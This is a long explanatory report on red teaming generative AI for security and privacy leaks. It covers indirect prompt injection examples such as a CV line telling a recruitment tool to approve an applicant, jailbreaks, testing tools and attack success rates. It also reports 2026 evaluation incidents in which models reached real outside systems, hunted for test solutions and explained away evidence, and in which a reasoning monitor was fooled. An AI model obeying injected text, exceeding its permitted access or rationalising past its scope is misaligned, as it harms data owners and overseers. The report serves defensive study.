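# Red teaming generative AI for security and privacy weaknesses, and how data governance shapes the findings

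## What red teaming, deployment and data governance mean for a language model

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary, or as a user who triggers a failure by accident, to find weaknesses before others do. Companies red team language models, the trained networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the products they build on them. Testers often check whether a product can leak data it has access to, such as an employee's salary, a customer's address or a password pasted into an email. Whether it can depends on the network, the deployment method (how a company makes the model available) and data governance (the rules and controls that determine which data an organisation collects, who may read it, where it flows and when it is deleted).

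### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US military formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

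Computer security adopted the idea, though accounts differ on when. "Tiger teams", which did similar work to red teams, existed by 1971, when the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run them against its Multics operating system. The CyberWire, a security news outlet, regards Anderson's 1972 report as the basis of penetration testing to this day. Majumdar and colleagues place tiger teams later, in the 1990s, and credit the US National Security Agency with the first red teams for classified systems, in the 1980s. A penetration test searches a computer system for flaws, while a red team works out what a particular adversary could achieve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as paraphrased by WTOP (2026), defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems.

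When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that, for generative AI, the term increasingly covers any deliberate attempt to provoke undesired or incorrect responses, whether or not security is at stake. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* therefore divides the work into security red teaming, which tests confidentiality, integrity and availability, and content-based red teaming, which looks for offensive, unsafe or other unwanted output.

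This report covers security and privacy failures. In a security failure, someone gains control or access that they should not have. In a privacy failure, personal data reaches the wrong person. This can happen without an attacker, as when an employee asks an innocent question and gets a colleague's medical letter in the answer. (NIST uses "privacy compromise" more broadly, to include theft of a company's proprietary information or of the model itself.) The report considers harmful content, such as abuse or instructions for making weapons, only where the technique that produces it also exposes data or gives an attacker control.

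### How a model turns a prompt into text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software cuts the prompt into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers, its embedding. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, in which each position can draw on the positions before it, and finishes with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In symbols, the model supplies

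P(next token | all the tokens so far)

and a reply is the result of repeating that step a few hundred times. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay the same throughout. What changes is the text on the right of the bar.

An email assistant shows why that matters for security. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The software combines the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request and the emails, some of them from strangers, into one sequence of tokens. Every token in that sequence can influence the next one the model predicts. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, states that the model does not distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next token.

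Developers try to supply the missing distinction with role tags, special markers that label each stretch of text as coming from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model. System instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat text from a tool, such as a fetched email, as information, not instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models maintain these distinctions internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a passage. Then they applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation about gardening. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers assigned an average probability of 85% to the reasoning role under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when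 the whole conversation was labelled as user text. So in that model, the classification depended almost entirely on the style of the text. The gardening result comes from one open model, but in others too, the classifiers mostly identified text written like a user's as user text, even under a tool tag.

Older technologies had the same defect, and engineers fixed it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, and a caller could interfere with the signals by whistling. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts how a new signalling standard moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s. In databases, SQL injection let text typed into a web form run as a command, until programmers adopted queries that keep the typed text separate from the command. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent place to separate instructions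 from data, and that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves a version of this claim, that perfect prevention is impossible where instructions and data share one representation and nothing in the architecture enforces a separation.

The second half of that condition leaves room for other designs. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data, so the same word enters the network as different numbers depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or a document. In *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), the system prompt, user input and reply run in separate streams, and two small models trained this way resisted prompt injection better without any special training against attacks. Even a clean separation would leave a gap, because false data can do damage when the model obeys no planted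 instruction, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out. For example, an assistant can copy a fraudulent account number from an invoice into a payment form while following only its user's instructions.

### The model and the system around it

The employee always uses the neural network as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

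The email assistant is a system in the same sense. Its system prompt sets out the model's job. Its safeguards are filters, which check inputs and outputs, and confirmation steps, such as a button the employee must press before a message is sent. A document search finds relevant passages in company files and adds them to the model's input, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Tools let the model send mail or change the calendar, which makes it an agent, a model that carries out tasks rather than only writing about them. A memory keeps notes from one conversation for the next. Logs record what happened, and administrators or an outside supplier may be able to read them.

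Nearly all of these parts can hold personal data, and fixing one does not fix the others. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that a defence against memorisation, in which a model's weights store training text closely enough for the model to reproduce it, does nothing about a document search with overly generous permissions. Access controls on the search do not protect a secret that a developer wrote into the system prompt. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue for testing the whole system because attackers do not care which part is the AI. They add that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure components. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red teaming concentrates on the model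 instead.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name in 2022, modelling it on SQL injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system, such as an employee who tells the email assistant to override the company's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, the attacker places the text in material the model will read while working, such as an email, web page or file. They named email programs with built-in language models as a target. The attacker needs no account or password there, because anyone who knows an employee's address can email text to be read by the assistant. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a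 line in a CV telling a recruitment tool's model to approve the application, and the model obeys.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Writers disagree on how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) treats them as separate problems, while Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a kind of prompt injection or the aim of one. Willison insists on the distinction because developers who think prompt injection means tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing will leave the problem to the chatbot's maker. But in an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the data at risk belongs to the user or the user's employer.

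### Deployment method and data governance

A deployment method specifies who hosts the model, which interface people use, and which safeguards, tools and data connections come with it. A company can run a model on its own machines or rent access to one over the internet. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. NIST (2025) links these choices to an attacker's abilities, which include querying a model, altering material the model will read, and altering the model itself. Employees can query the email assistant, and any stranger with an email account can alter what it reads by sending a message. Anyone can alter their own copy of an open-weight model, but removing the refusals from that copy doesn't give an outsider access to the company's mailboxes.

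Data governance predates language models, and its main instruments are simple to describe:

- Access rights determine who may open a mailbox or file, and so what an assistant acting for that person should be able to open.
- Labels mark a document as, say, public or confidential, which gives software something to act on.
- Provenance is the record of where data came from, for example whether an email's author was a colleague or a stranger.
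- Retention rules set how long the company keeps data.
- Deletion removes it, ideally along with the copies.

Language models strain older data governance arrangements by creating copies of data. According to Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, data governance developed around records with an owner, a location and a lifecycle, whereas generative systems continuously retrieve, infer, generate and remember information. When the employee deletes an email, the assistant's memory may still contain a summary of it, and the logs may still contain the full text. Good security practice can make this worse. David C advises companies to log enough to spot an attack, potentially including the model's full input and output, but each such log also stores other people's correspondence and needs its own access rights and deletion date.

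### Four conditions for a leak

For the email assistant to leak a salary list, four things have to be true. The list is present somewhere in the system or in the model's training data. The model can reach it. Something, whether an attack or an innocent question, brings the model to reveal it. And the output reaches someone not entitled to it. The probability of a leak is then a product in which each factor assumes the ones before it:

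P(leak) = P(present) × P(reachable | present) × P(revealed | present and reachable) × P(wrong recipient | present, reachable and revealed)

This is an aid to reading the evidence, not a published risk model, and nobody has measured all four factors for a real company. As an invented example, suppose that half of all mailboxes still contain a salary list, that the assistant can open it in 80% of those, that a hostile email gets the contents into a reply 5% of the time, and that half of such replies can leave the company. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1%. Training the model to comply with hostile emails half as often would reduce this to 0.5%, as would a retention rule that deletes the list from half the mailboxes that hold it. If the assistant cannot send anything outside the company, the figure for outsiders is zero, however often the model complies.

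Governance mostly sets the first factor, through collection, retention and deletion. Access rights and the deployment's data connections set the second, which is high in companies with a lot of oversharing, where permissions let employees open files they were never meant to see. The third depends mainly on the model and partly on the safeguards around it. The fourth depends on the deployment, which determines where output can go, and on governance, because access rights define who counts as the wrong recipient. For training data, governance determines whether a record goes into the training set, but whether the model can reach it afterwards depends on memorisation, which is a property of the model. The factors also don't change independently, since a more capable model may be both harder to trick and better at finding a forgotten spreadsheet.

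Willison advises users of AI agents never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and warns against it because no known filter catches every attack. Removing the private data or the outgoing channel prevents this kind of data theft without any improvement in the model.

Tests usually fix some of the factors in advance. *Multi-Stream LLMs* gives an illustrative example in which a password is already in the model's input and a malicious request tries to extract it. This setup fixes the first two factors at 1 and tests only the third. A good score on such a test doesn't show whether a given company's assistant has passwords within reach, or who would see the reply if it revealed one.

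## How a company plans and carries out a red-team exercise

A company that tests its own email assistant has to choose the secret to target and the attacker to imitate, both of which a ready-made test would supply. Its testers decide which harm to look for and map the system, then agree with its owners on what they may attack, and prepare accounts and data. They probe the system by hand and with tools, judge how serious each finding is, and report it. Engineers fix what they can, and the testers attack the system again.

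OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, divides the work slightly differently. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The order is much the same, but more of the phases correspond to an attacker's steps. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July from a draft. In reconnaissance, testers work out a product's design from the outside, for instance by inferring which family of models runs it from the way it refuses requests. In the persistence phase, they test whether a compromise can last beyond a single chat by corrupting an agent's memory or tools. A company testing its own assistant can shorten reconnaissance by asking the engineers, but then it won't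 learn what an outsider could find out. It can't skip persistence if the assistant has a memory. The manual has no separate phase for preparing test data, though this takes much of the effort in privacy testing.

### Choosing the harm and mapping the system

A good red-team brief names a harm, such as someone outside the company obtaining the salary list through the email assistant, or an employee seeing a colleague's medical letter. A brief to "find weaknesses" gives testers no way to decide where to start or when to stop. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which dates from 2018, also starts from what a system can do and where people use it. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the team's example of a model that might write fiction in one product and summarise medical records in another. The team also warns that larger models can carry more risk, partly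 because they follow a user's instructions more closely.

A harm also has to break some rule. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *garak*, which introduces a testing tool of that name, that an attack presupposes some explicit knowledge of what the application's builder intended. Suppose the email assistant shows the salary list to a manager's deputy. This is correct behavior if the deputy covers for the manager on pay, but a privacy failure if the deputy has access only because an administrator once shared the wrong folder. The testers can establish that the deputy saw the list, but only the person responsible for the salary data can tell them whether the deputy should have. A company that has never written down who may see which data will therefore argue at length about which of the red team's odd outputs are findings.

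Testers map how text enters the system, which stores the system can read and how data can leave. In NeuralTrust's description of the manual, they also mark the trust boundaries between the parts and the guardrails on them, then add known threats to the map to produce a test plan. For the email assistant, text enters through strangers' emails, attachments and meeting invitations. The assistant can read the mailbox, the shared folders and its own memory. The ways out include sent mail, calendar entries and, if an outside supplier can read them, the logs.

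AI agents need a fuller map of possible attacks because they can take actions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes new methods for anticipating attacks on agents. The methods cover tool misuse, escalating permissions, interference between agents, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a system to store false information in its memory. More than 3,000 Microsoft engineers attended workshops on these methods.

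### Microsoft's record and its five-part scheme

Microsoft has published more about its practice than most companies. It says that by October 2024 its red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. According to SC Media, the operations date from 2021, and 45% of the products were applications and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. About three quarters of the products were therefore built around a model rather than being models themselves.

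Microsoft's central red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times as many as the year before. The company's wider review process handled nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but the central team can evidently attack only a small part of what the company releases. Microsoft reserves the team for novel and high-impact technology, while product teams make their own assessments under company-wide rules.

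The team describes each operation under five headings. The system is what the team is testing, and the actor is the person the team imitates, who may be an attacker or an everyday user. Tactics, techniques and procedures, a phrase from conventional security, cover what the actor does, from the general aim of each step to its details. The weakness is the flaw that makes those actions possible, and the impact is the result. The table applies the scheme to two possible failures of the email assistant.

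| | A stranger steals the salary list | An employee sees a medical letter |
|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that reads incoming mail and can send replies | Assistant that searches shared folders |
| Actor | Anyone who knows an employee's address | A colleague with no bad intent |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Indirect prompt injection in an email | None: an ordinary question about staffing |
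| Weakness | The model acts on text in the email, and the assistant sends mail without confirmation | Folder permissions wider than anyone meant |
| Impact | Salaries leave the company | Health information reaches a colleague |

In the right-hand column, the model correctly finds a relevant document that the employee has permission to open and uses it to answer the question. Neither better training against attacks nor a filter for hostile prompts would change this result. A team that recorded only attackers under "actor" might never run this test.

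The two weaknesses in the left-hand column need fixes from different organizations. Only the developer that trained the model can try to make it ignore instructions in emails, and it may not succeed. The company that built the assistant can add a confirmation step itself, probably within days.

### Permission, accounts and test data

A red team needs permission to attack a system, so the testers and the system's owners agree rules of engagement before anyone sends a prompt. The rules cover which systems the testers may attack and on which dates, what they must do if they come across real personal data, and who can stop the exercise. With a language model, it is easy to misjudge whose permission is needed. A company can authorise an attack on its own assistant, but it can't give permission on behalf of the supplier whose servers may run the model or the customers the assistant may write to.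 Testers therefore need to comply with the supplier's terms as well as get their employer's consent, and should have the assistant send mail only to addresses they control.

They also need several accounts, because the assistant's access depends on whose permissions it is using. For the salary list, a sensible minimum is an ordinary employee, someone in human resources, and an outsider with only an email address. Running the whole exercise from an administrator's account would be a mistake, because an administrator is allowed to open everything. The assistant would appear to reach far more than it does for most staff, and no document it produced would count as overshared.

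Choosing between invented and real data is harder. Testers can fill a mailbox with fictional employees, give each a salary that appears nowhere else, and then search every reply, outgoing message and log for those figures. If the assistant leaks a salary, nobody is harmed, and the testers know which document it came from.

A test on an invented mailbox with invented permissions can show whether the assistant respects the access rights the testers set up, but not whether the company's real access rights are appropriate. To check those, the testers have to work with the real folders. They can limit their exposure to sensitive data by planting harmless marked files there and seeing who can retrieve them, or by recording that an account could open a sensitive file and noting only its location. If the testers do read real medical letters, they are seeing data they weren't supposed to see, so the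 company needs a reason for their access and a date on which it ends.

### Probing by hand

Microsoft's team advises against starting with the most sophisticated attack. SC Media reports that real attackers tend to choose simple, cheap methods over ones that need detailed mathematical access to a model. In the guide from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, testers begin with individual prompts and then carry out attack scenarios against the whole system. The prompts show how the model tends to respond, and the scenarios show whether those responses could lead to harm.

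Two of Microsoft's findings show how much that second stage includes. One concerned a video-processing system that used generative AI and relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. An attacker who uploaded a malicious video file could potentially have reached internal resources and gained higher privileges. The flaw was in ordinary software and would have existed without any AI. The usual remedy is to update the component and limit what it can reach, in case the next version also has a flaw.

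In the other operation, the team combined several weaknesses, first using prompt injection to learn which internal functions an application could call, then getting the model to write a script that called them. When the script ran, it sent private user data out of the system. Each step depended on the one before, and people planned the sequence by looking at the system as a whole.

A test of the model alone would have missed both. Someone sending prompts to the model has no reason to examine a video decoder. In the second case, such a test might have shown that the model would write the script, but this would have looked like a minor failure to follow instructions, because a model tested alone has no internal functions to call, nowhere to run code and no users whose data could leak. Private data was at risk because the application let the script run with access to it.

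Based on experience of this kind, Microsoft's red team assumes that a model that receives untrusted input can be made to produce any output. If the input also contains private information, the team assumes that the model may reveal it. This is deliberately pessimistic, since models resist many attacks. In the formula for a leak, it sets the third factor, the chance that the model reveals data within its reach, to 1, so designers have to rely on the other three factors to limit the risk.

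If the email assistant's designers assume that the model can be tricked, they can ask why it needs to see the salary list and a stranger's email at the same time and, if it does, where its output can go. Testers can also assume that the model has been tricked and trace what it could then read and send, instead of spending a week looking for the wording that tricks it. They still need some real attacks, if only because engineers are more easily persuaded to fix something they have watched happen.

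### What PyRIT and garak automate

Much of the remaining work consists of repeatedly producing test inputs, sending them and reading the replies. Two free tools, PyRIT from Microsoft and garak from the chip maker NVIDIA, automate a large part of this.

PyRIT began as a set of one-off scripts. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe six components that testers can combine:

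- Datasets supply the test prompts.
- Converters alter them, for example by rephrasing or translating.
- Targets deliver them to the system. A target can also be an email or a web page that the system will read later, which is what a test of the email assistant needs.
- Scorers judge the replies, using fixed rules or another model.
- Orchestrators run the sequence, and can put a second model in charge of the attack so that it adapts to each answer.
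- Memory stores every exchange.

In a demonstration, PyRIT attacked Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password through ten levels of increasing difficulty. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT obtained the passwords for the first four levels. Attacking models have improved greatly since 2024, so this result is a poor guide to what such a tool can do now. The set-up is still a good template for a leak test because the secret is invented and a correct password proves that the attack worked.

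garak works more like a scanner. Derczynski and colleagues modelled it on Nmap, a program that sends messages across a network and analyses what comes back. Each of garak's probes looks for one kind of weakness, sending up to thousands of prompts in a run. Some try to make a model repeat its training data, and others try to get it to send a conversation to an outside server. Detectors then score the replies, and the final report puts the most successful probes first. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, presents the tool to developers who have built an internal chatbot on an open-weight model and want to test it on hardware they already own. A scan like that is a reasonable first look at a model, but it won't reveal that the chatbot's document search ignores folder permissions unless someone writes a test for it.

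Scoring the replies is the weakest part of the exercise. Derczynski and colleagues call recognising when a language model has gone wrong a severely challenging open problem. garak's simplest detectors search for particular words, so each finds only the problem it was written for. A detector looking for a salary of 52,300 would catch that number but miss "a little over fifty-two thousand". It might also flag a matching figure that the model made up. Classifiers and models used as judges handle paraphrase better but also make errors, and Microsoft's researchers have found significant gaps in the validity of evaluations in which one AI system assesses another. A person therefore has to compare a sample of the replies with the source documents.

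An agent's reply may be the wrong thing to score because, as Darapaneni and colleagues point out, an agent can answer politely while sending data out through a tool. They want testers to compare what an agent can do with what its documentation declares, to test its limits on authority, data, resources and time, and to plant something in one session and follow its effects into later ones. Testing tools are adding support for agents. PyRIT can score an agent's tool calls, and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs an agent with its tools in a closed environment.

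Automated tools can now also choose prompts as well as send them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) proposes that an agent should organise the testing while a human operator concentrates on strategy, and cites a study in which 69.5% of automated attempts succeeded, compared with 47.6% of manual ones. People still decide before testing whose data matters and which failures would hurt someone, and decide afterwards whether a result is a finding. Microsoft's team adds that tools don't supply subject expertise, cultural knowledge or emotional intelligence. A payroll clerk, for example, may notice that a harmless-looking table of job grades is enough to work out everyone's pay.

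### Severity, repairs and repeated rounds

Testers usually find more problems than engineers can fix at once, so someone has to rank them. Microsoft uses a published "bug bar" that defines categories and severity levels for common security vulnerabilities and content problems in AI systems. According to NeuralTrust, in the impact phase of the OWASP manual, testers determine which data a weakness exposed and how far the damage could spread, and rate the finding on a consistent scale.

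Such a scale can reverse a first impression of which finding is more serious. Suppose an elaborate attack extracts one salary in one out of fifty attempts, while an ordinary question about staffing returns a medical letter every time, for any employee who asks. The medical letter is the more urgent problem because it can be exposed without an attacker and has quite possibly leaked already.

A useful report lets someone else reproduce the result. For a language model, the report needs to include more than the prompt, because the outcome also depends on the model version, the system prompt, the account's permissions and the documents in the search index, any of which may change the following week. Derczynski and colleagues note that developers update live models, sometimes from day to day. Darapaneni and colleagues also expect testers to be able to explain a finding from the record of where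 the data came from and how it moved, and they count a gap in that record as a second finding. For example, if an assistant reveals a salary and nobody can work out which copy of the salary list it used, the company will struggle to be sure that it has deleted the right file.

The company then assigns the repair to whoever controls the faulty part, whether that is a folder's owner, the assistant's developers or the model's supplier. Testers then check the repair, which OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* treats as a separate step. Repeating the original attack once proves little, because the model's replies vary and a filter may block only that exact wording. Testers therefore try variants. They also check that the assistant still does its job, since one that refused to discuss any email would pass every security test. According to NeuralTrust, the company can also turn a successful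 attack into an automatic test that runs whenever the software changes, and its defenders can watch for the attack in live traffic.

Microsoft's team calls repeated rounds of attack and repair "break-fix cycles". It uses them to make successful attacks progressively harder, but doesn't expect them to produce a secure system. SC Media reports the team's view that these risks can only be mitigated, not eliminated. For the same reason, Microsoft treats red teaming as a first step, followed by separate work to measure, manage and govern the risks it finds. A red team can show that the assistant leaks salaries, but systematic measurement is needed to find out how often it does so across a million ordinary conversations.

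### Testers from outside

Employees know the system well, which helps them map it but can make them overlook what an outsider would try. They may also lack the languages or specialist knowledge that a test needs. In its 2026 report, Microsoft lists ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and eight firms and government institutes with deep knowledge of dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute that let government evaluators examine its models and systems.

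In July 2026 Microsoft added an External Red Team Alliance. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes its two parts. The first funds AI safety and security research at 18 university laboratories on six continents through unrestricted gifts, so Microsoft doesn't require particular results or tie the work to its products. The second is a network of specialists who can join red-team operations when the internal team doesn't know enough about a language, region or type of attack.

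The first part seems small, judging by one recipient. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reports a gift of $25,000 to the University of Washington. That is useful to a laboratory but wouldn't pay for a long test of a commercial product, and recipients aren't required to run one. The operational network is closer to red teaming in the usual sense. Siva Kumar calls outside expertise essential in many cases.

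Outside testers complicate data governance. To test the email assistant properly, they need accounts, a description of the system and perhaps its logs, each of which gives another organisation access to company information. Using invented data makes this access much easier to accept. A contract can settle who keeps the results and when the accounts close. It should also state who is responsible for the test environment, because confusion over this caused problems for two well-resourced organisations in 2026.

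### Checking that the test is isolated

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had gained access to other organisations' real systems. Both companies were measuring how well a model without the usual public-release safeguards could carry out a cyberattack when told to. They weren't looking for data leaks in a product, but anyone who tests an agent by letting it act also needs a closed environment, and these cases show two ways it can fail.

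Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents affecting three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything before it contacted them.

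According to OpenAI (2026), its models were deliberately isolated in a test environment with no direct internet access, yet they reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the solutions to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists what they obtained there, including credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They could also read 956 stored secrets within OpenAI's own network, including credentials for its security monitoring.

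The two failures call for different precautions. Anthropic says that measures such as carefully checking every internet path before a test and watching the logs during it could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. A tester can check the paths easily by trying to reach something outside from within the environment and confirming that the attempt fails. OpenAI's environment might well have passed such a simple check, because it had no direct connection to the internet. Protection there has to come from monitoring and from keeping valuable credentials away from the machines that run the tests. OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls and accepted that this would slow its research.

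A sentence in the prompt cannot replace either. In a later assessment, published in September, Anthropic noted that none of its prompts had stated which systems were in scope. It also revised its July explanation, which had largely accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. On closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

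For the email assistant, the riskiest connection is outgoing mail. Switching it off would remove what the testers want to examine, so they can instead route every message to their own server. Before the exercise begins, they can send a test message to an outside address and confirm that it doesn't arrive. Using invented data limits the damage if the rerouting fails. Anthropic took a comparable precaution by running its tests on separate machines with no access to its customers' data.

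### Who keeps the results

A red-team exercise produces a sensitive archive. PyRIT's memory stores the original and altered forms of each prompt with the reply, and testers can export these records to local files or keep them in a central database. garak writes a complete log of each run and a second log of only the successful attacks. If the email assistant disclosed real medical letters, the second log contains both the letters and the prompts that obtained them, so it would be more valuable to a thief than the mailbox.

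The tools can also pass data on. If a PyRIT scorer is a commercial model hosted by another company, that company receives every reply the scorer judges, including any leaked salaries. garak can upload the vulnerabilities it discovers to a public database if the user chooses. This helps other defenders, but the company should decide before the run whether to allow it and check what the entries contain. One component of garak is trained to attack using past dialogues in which models failed, including by leaking private information. If a team trained such a component on its own logs, its employees' data could end up in the weights of another model.

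It is probably right to delete records containing real personal data soon after the repairs, but early deletion can destroy evidence of incidents that nobody has found yet. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and was found only in August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. With a six-month retention period, the record of the January run might have been gone. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found nothing else as severe. Companies that test with invented data can keep their transcripts for years without much worry. Where real data has got in, they can remove the names and contents but keep a record of which account made the request, which files the assistant opened, and where it tried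 to send the result.

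## What an attack success rate measures, and how it changes with the interface

Red teams and model developers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reached the goal. The two shares can differ more than tenfold in the same test. Suppose testers try to steal the salary list from the email assistant in 20 scenarios, each with its own mailbox and task, and send ten hostile emails in each. If 12 of the 200 emails work, the rate per attempt is 6%. The rate per scenario is 10% if all 12 successes are in two scenarios, and 60% if each is in a different scenario.

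For n scenarios with k attempts in each, and s_i successful attempts in scenario i, the definitions are

rate per attempt = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / (n × k)

rate per scenario = (number of scenarios in which s_i is at least 1) / n

The rate per attempt estimates how often a single hostile email works, averaged over the scenarios. The rate per scenario estimates the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds at least once in k tries. Extra tries can't undo a success, so this rate never falls as k grows, and it is nearly meaningless unless k is reported.

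Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains an extreme case of an average success rate that doesn't match the rate in any individual scenario. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results.) In one test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Of those 2,800 attempts, 0.54% succeeded, or about 15, all in a single scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. Counted by scenario instead of by attempt, the attacker succeeded in 1 of 14, or 7.1%.

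### Claude Opus 4.6 in code and on a screen

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model released in February 2026, show how much the attack success rate can vary for a single model. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of indirect prompt injection in coding environments and in graphical computer use, where the model operates a screen interface. Both tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from the AI security company Gray Swan. The figures below are for extended thinking, a setting where the model reasons at length before acting.

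In coding, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, even without safeguards. In graphical computer use without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of scenarios. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. With extended thinking off, the coding result was still zero, and the computer-use rates without safeguards rose slightly to 20.0% and 85.7%.

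The percentages for 200 attempts are less precise than they look. The Opus 5 card lists 14 computer-use scenarios, and every February figure for 200 attempts matches a whole number of scenarios out of 14. So 78.6% is almost certainly 11 scenarios, and 57.1% is 8. The safeguards therefore protected three more scenarios against an attacker with 200 tries.

### Why 200 attempts did not break everything

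If every attempt had the same chance p of success, and no attempt affected another, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 17.8%, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.822^10, or 86%, after ten attempts and 98% after twenty. The chance of 200 failures in a row would be far below one in a billion, yet this happened in about three of the 14 scenarios. The reported success rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts is lower than the formula predicts for ten.

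The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If three scenarios never fail and the other 11 each fail in 22.7% of attempts, the average per attempt is 17.8% and the attacker eventually breaks 11 of 14, which matches both published figures. Ten attempts would then break about 73% of scenarios instead of 86%. The real failure rates surely don't divide so neatly into two groups. Even the three unbroken scenarios may have had some weakness, since a scenario that fails in 1.5% of attempts would still have about a one in twenty chance of remaining unbroken after 200.

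The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful for an attacker that learns. Learning should make later attempts more successful, but an attacker that keeps refining a bad idea may make 200 attempts that amount to only a few different ones. Two summary figures aren't enough to separate this effect from differences between scenarios.

Other results also fall below the formula's prediction. For Claude Opus 4.5 in coding, with extended thinking and no safeguards, single attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time. If attempts were independent, 200 tries would break 45% of scenarios, but Anthropic reports 10.0%. A company therefore has to run repeated attempts to learn what a persistent attacker would achieve, because it can't calculate that from single attempts.

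The same problem arises when one attacker writes to many people. If an email has a 0.2% chance of tricking the assistant and goes to 1,000 employees, the expected number of successes is two. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 86%. But all the employees use the same model with the same instructions, so a given email may well work on dozens of mailboxes or on none. Anthropic similarly points out that one hostile text on a public page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it.

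### What the comparison between interfaces leaves open

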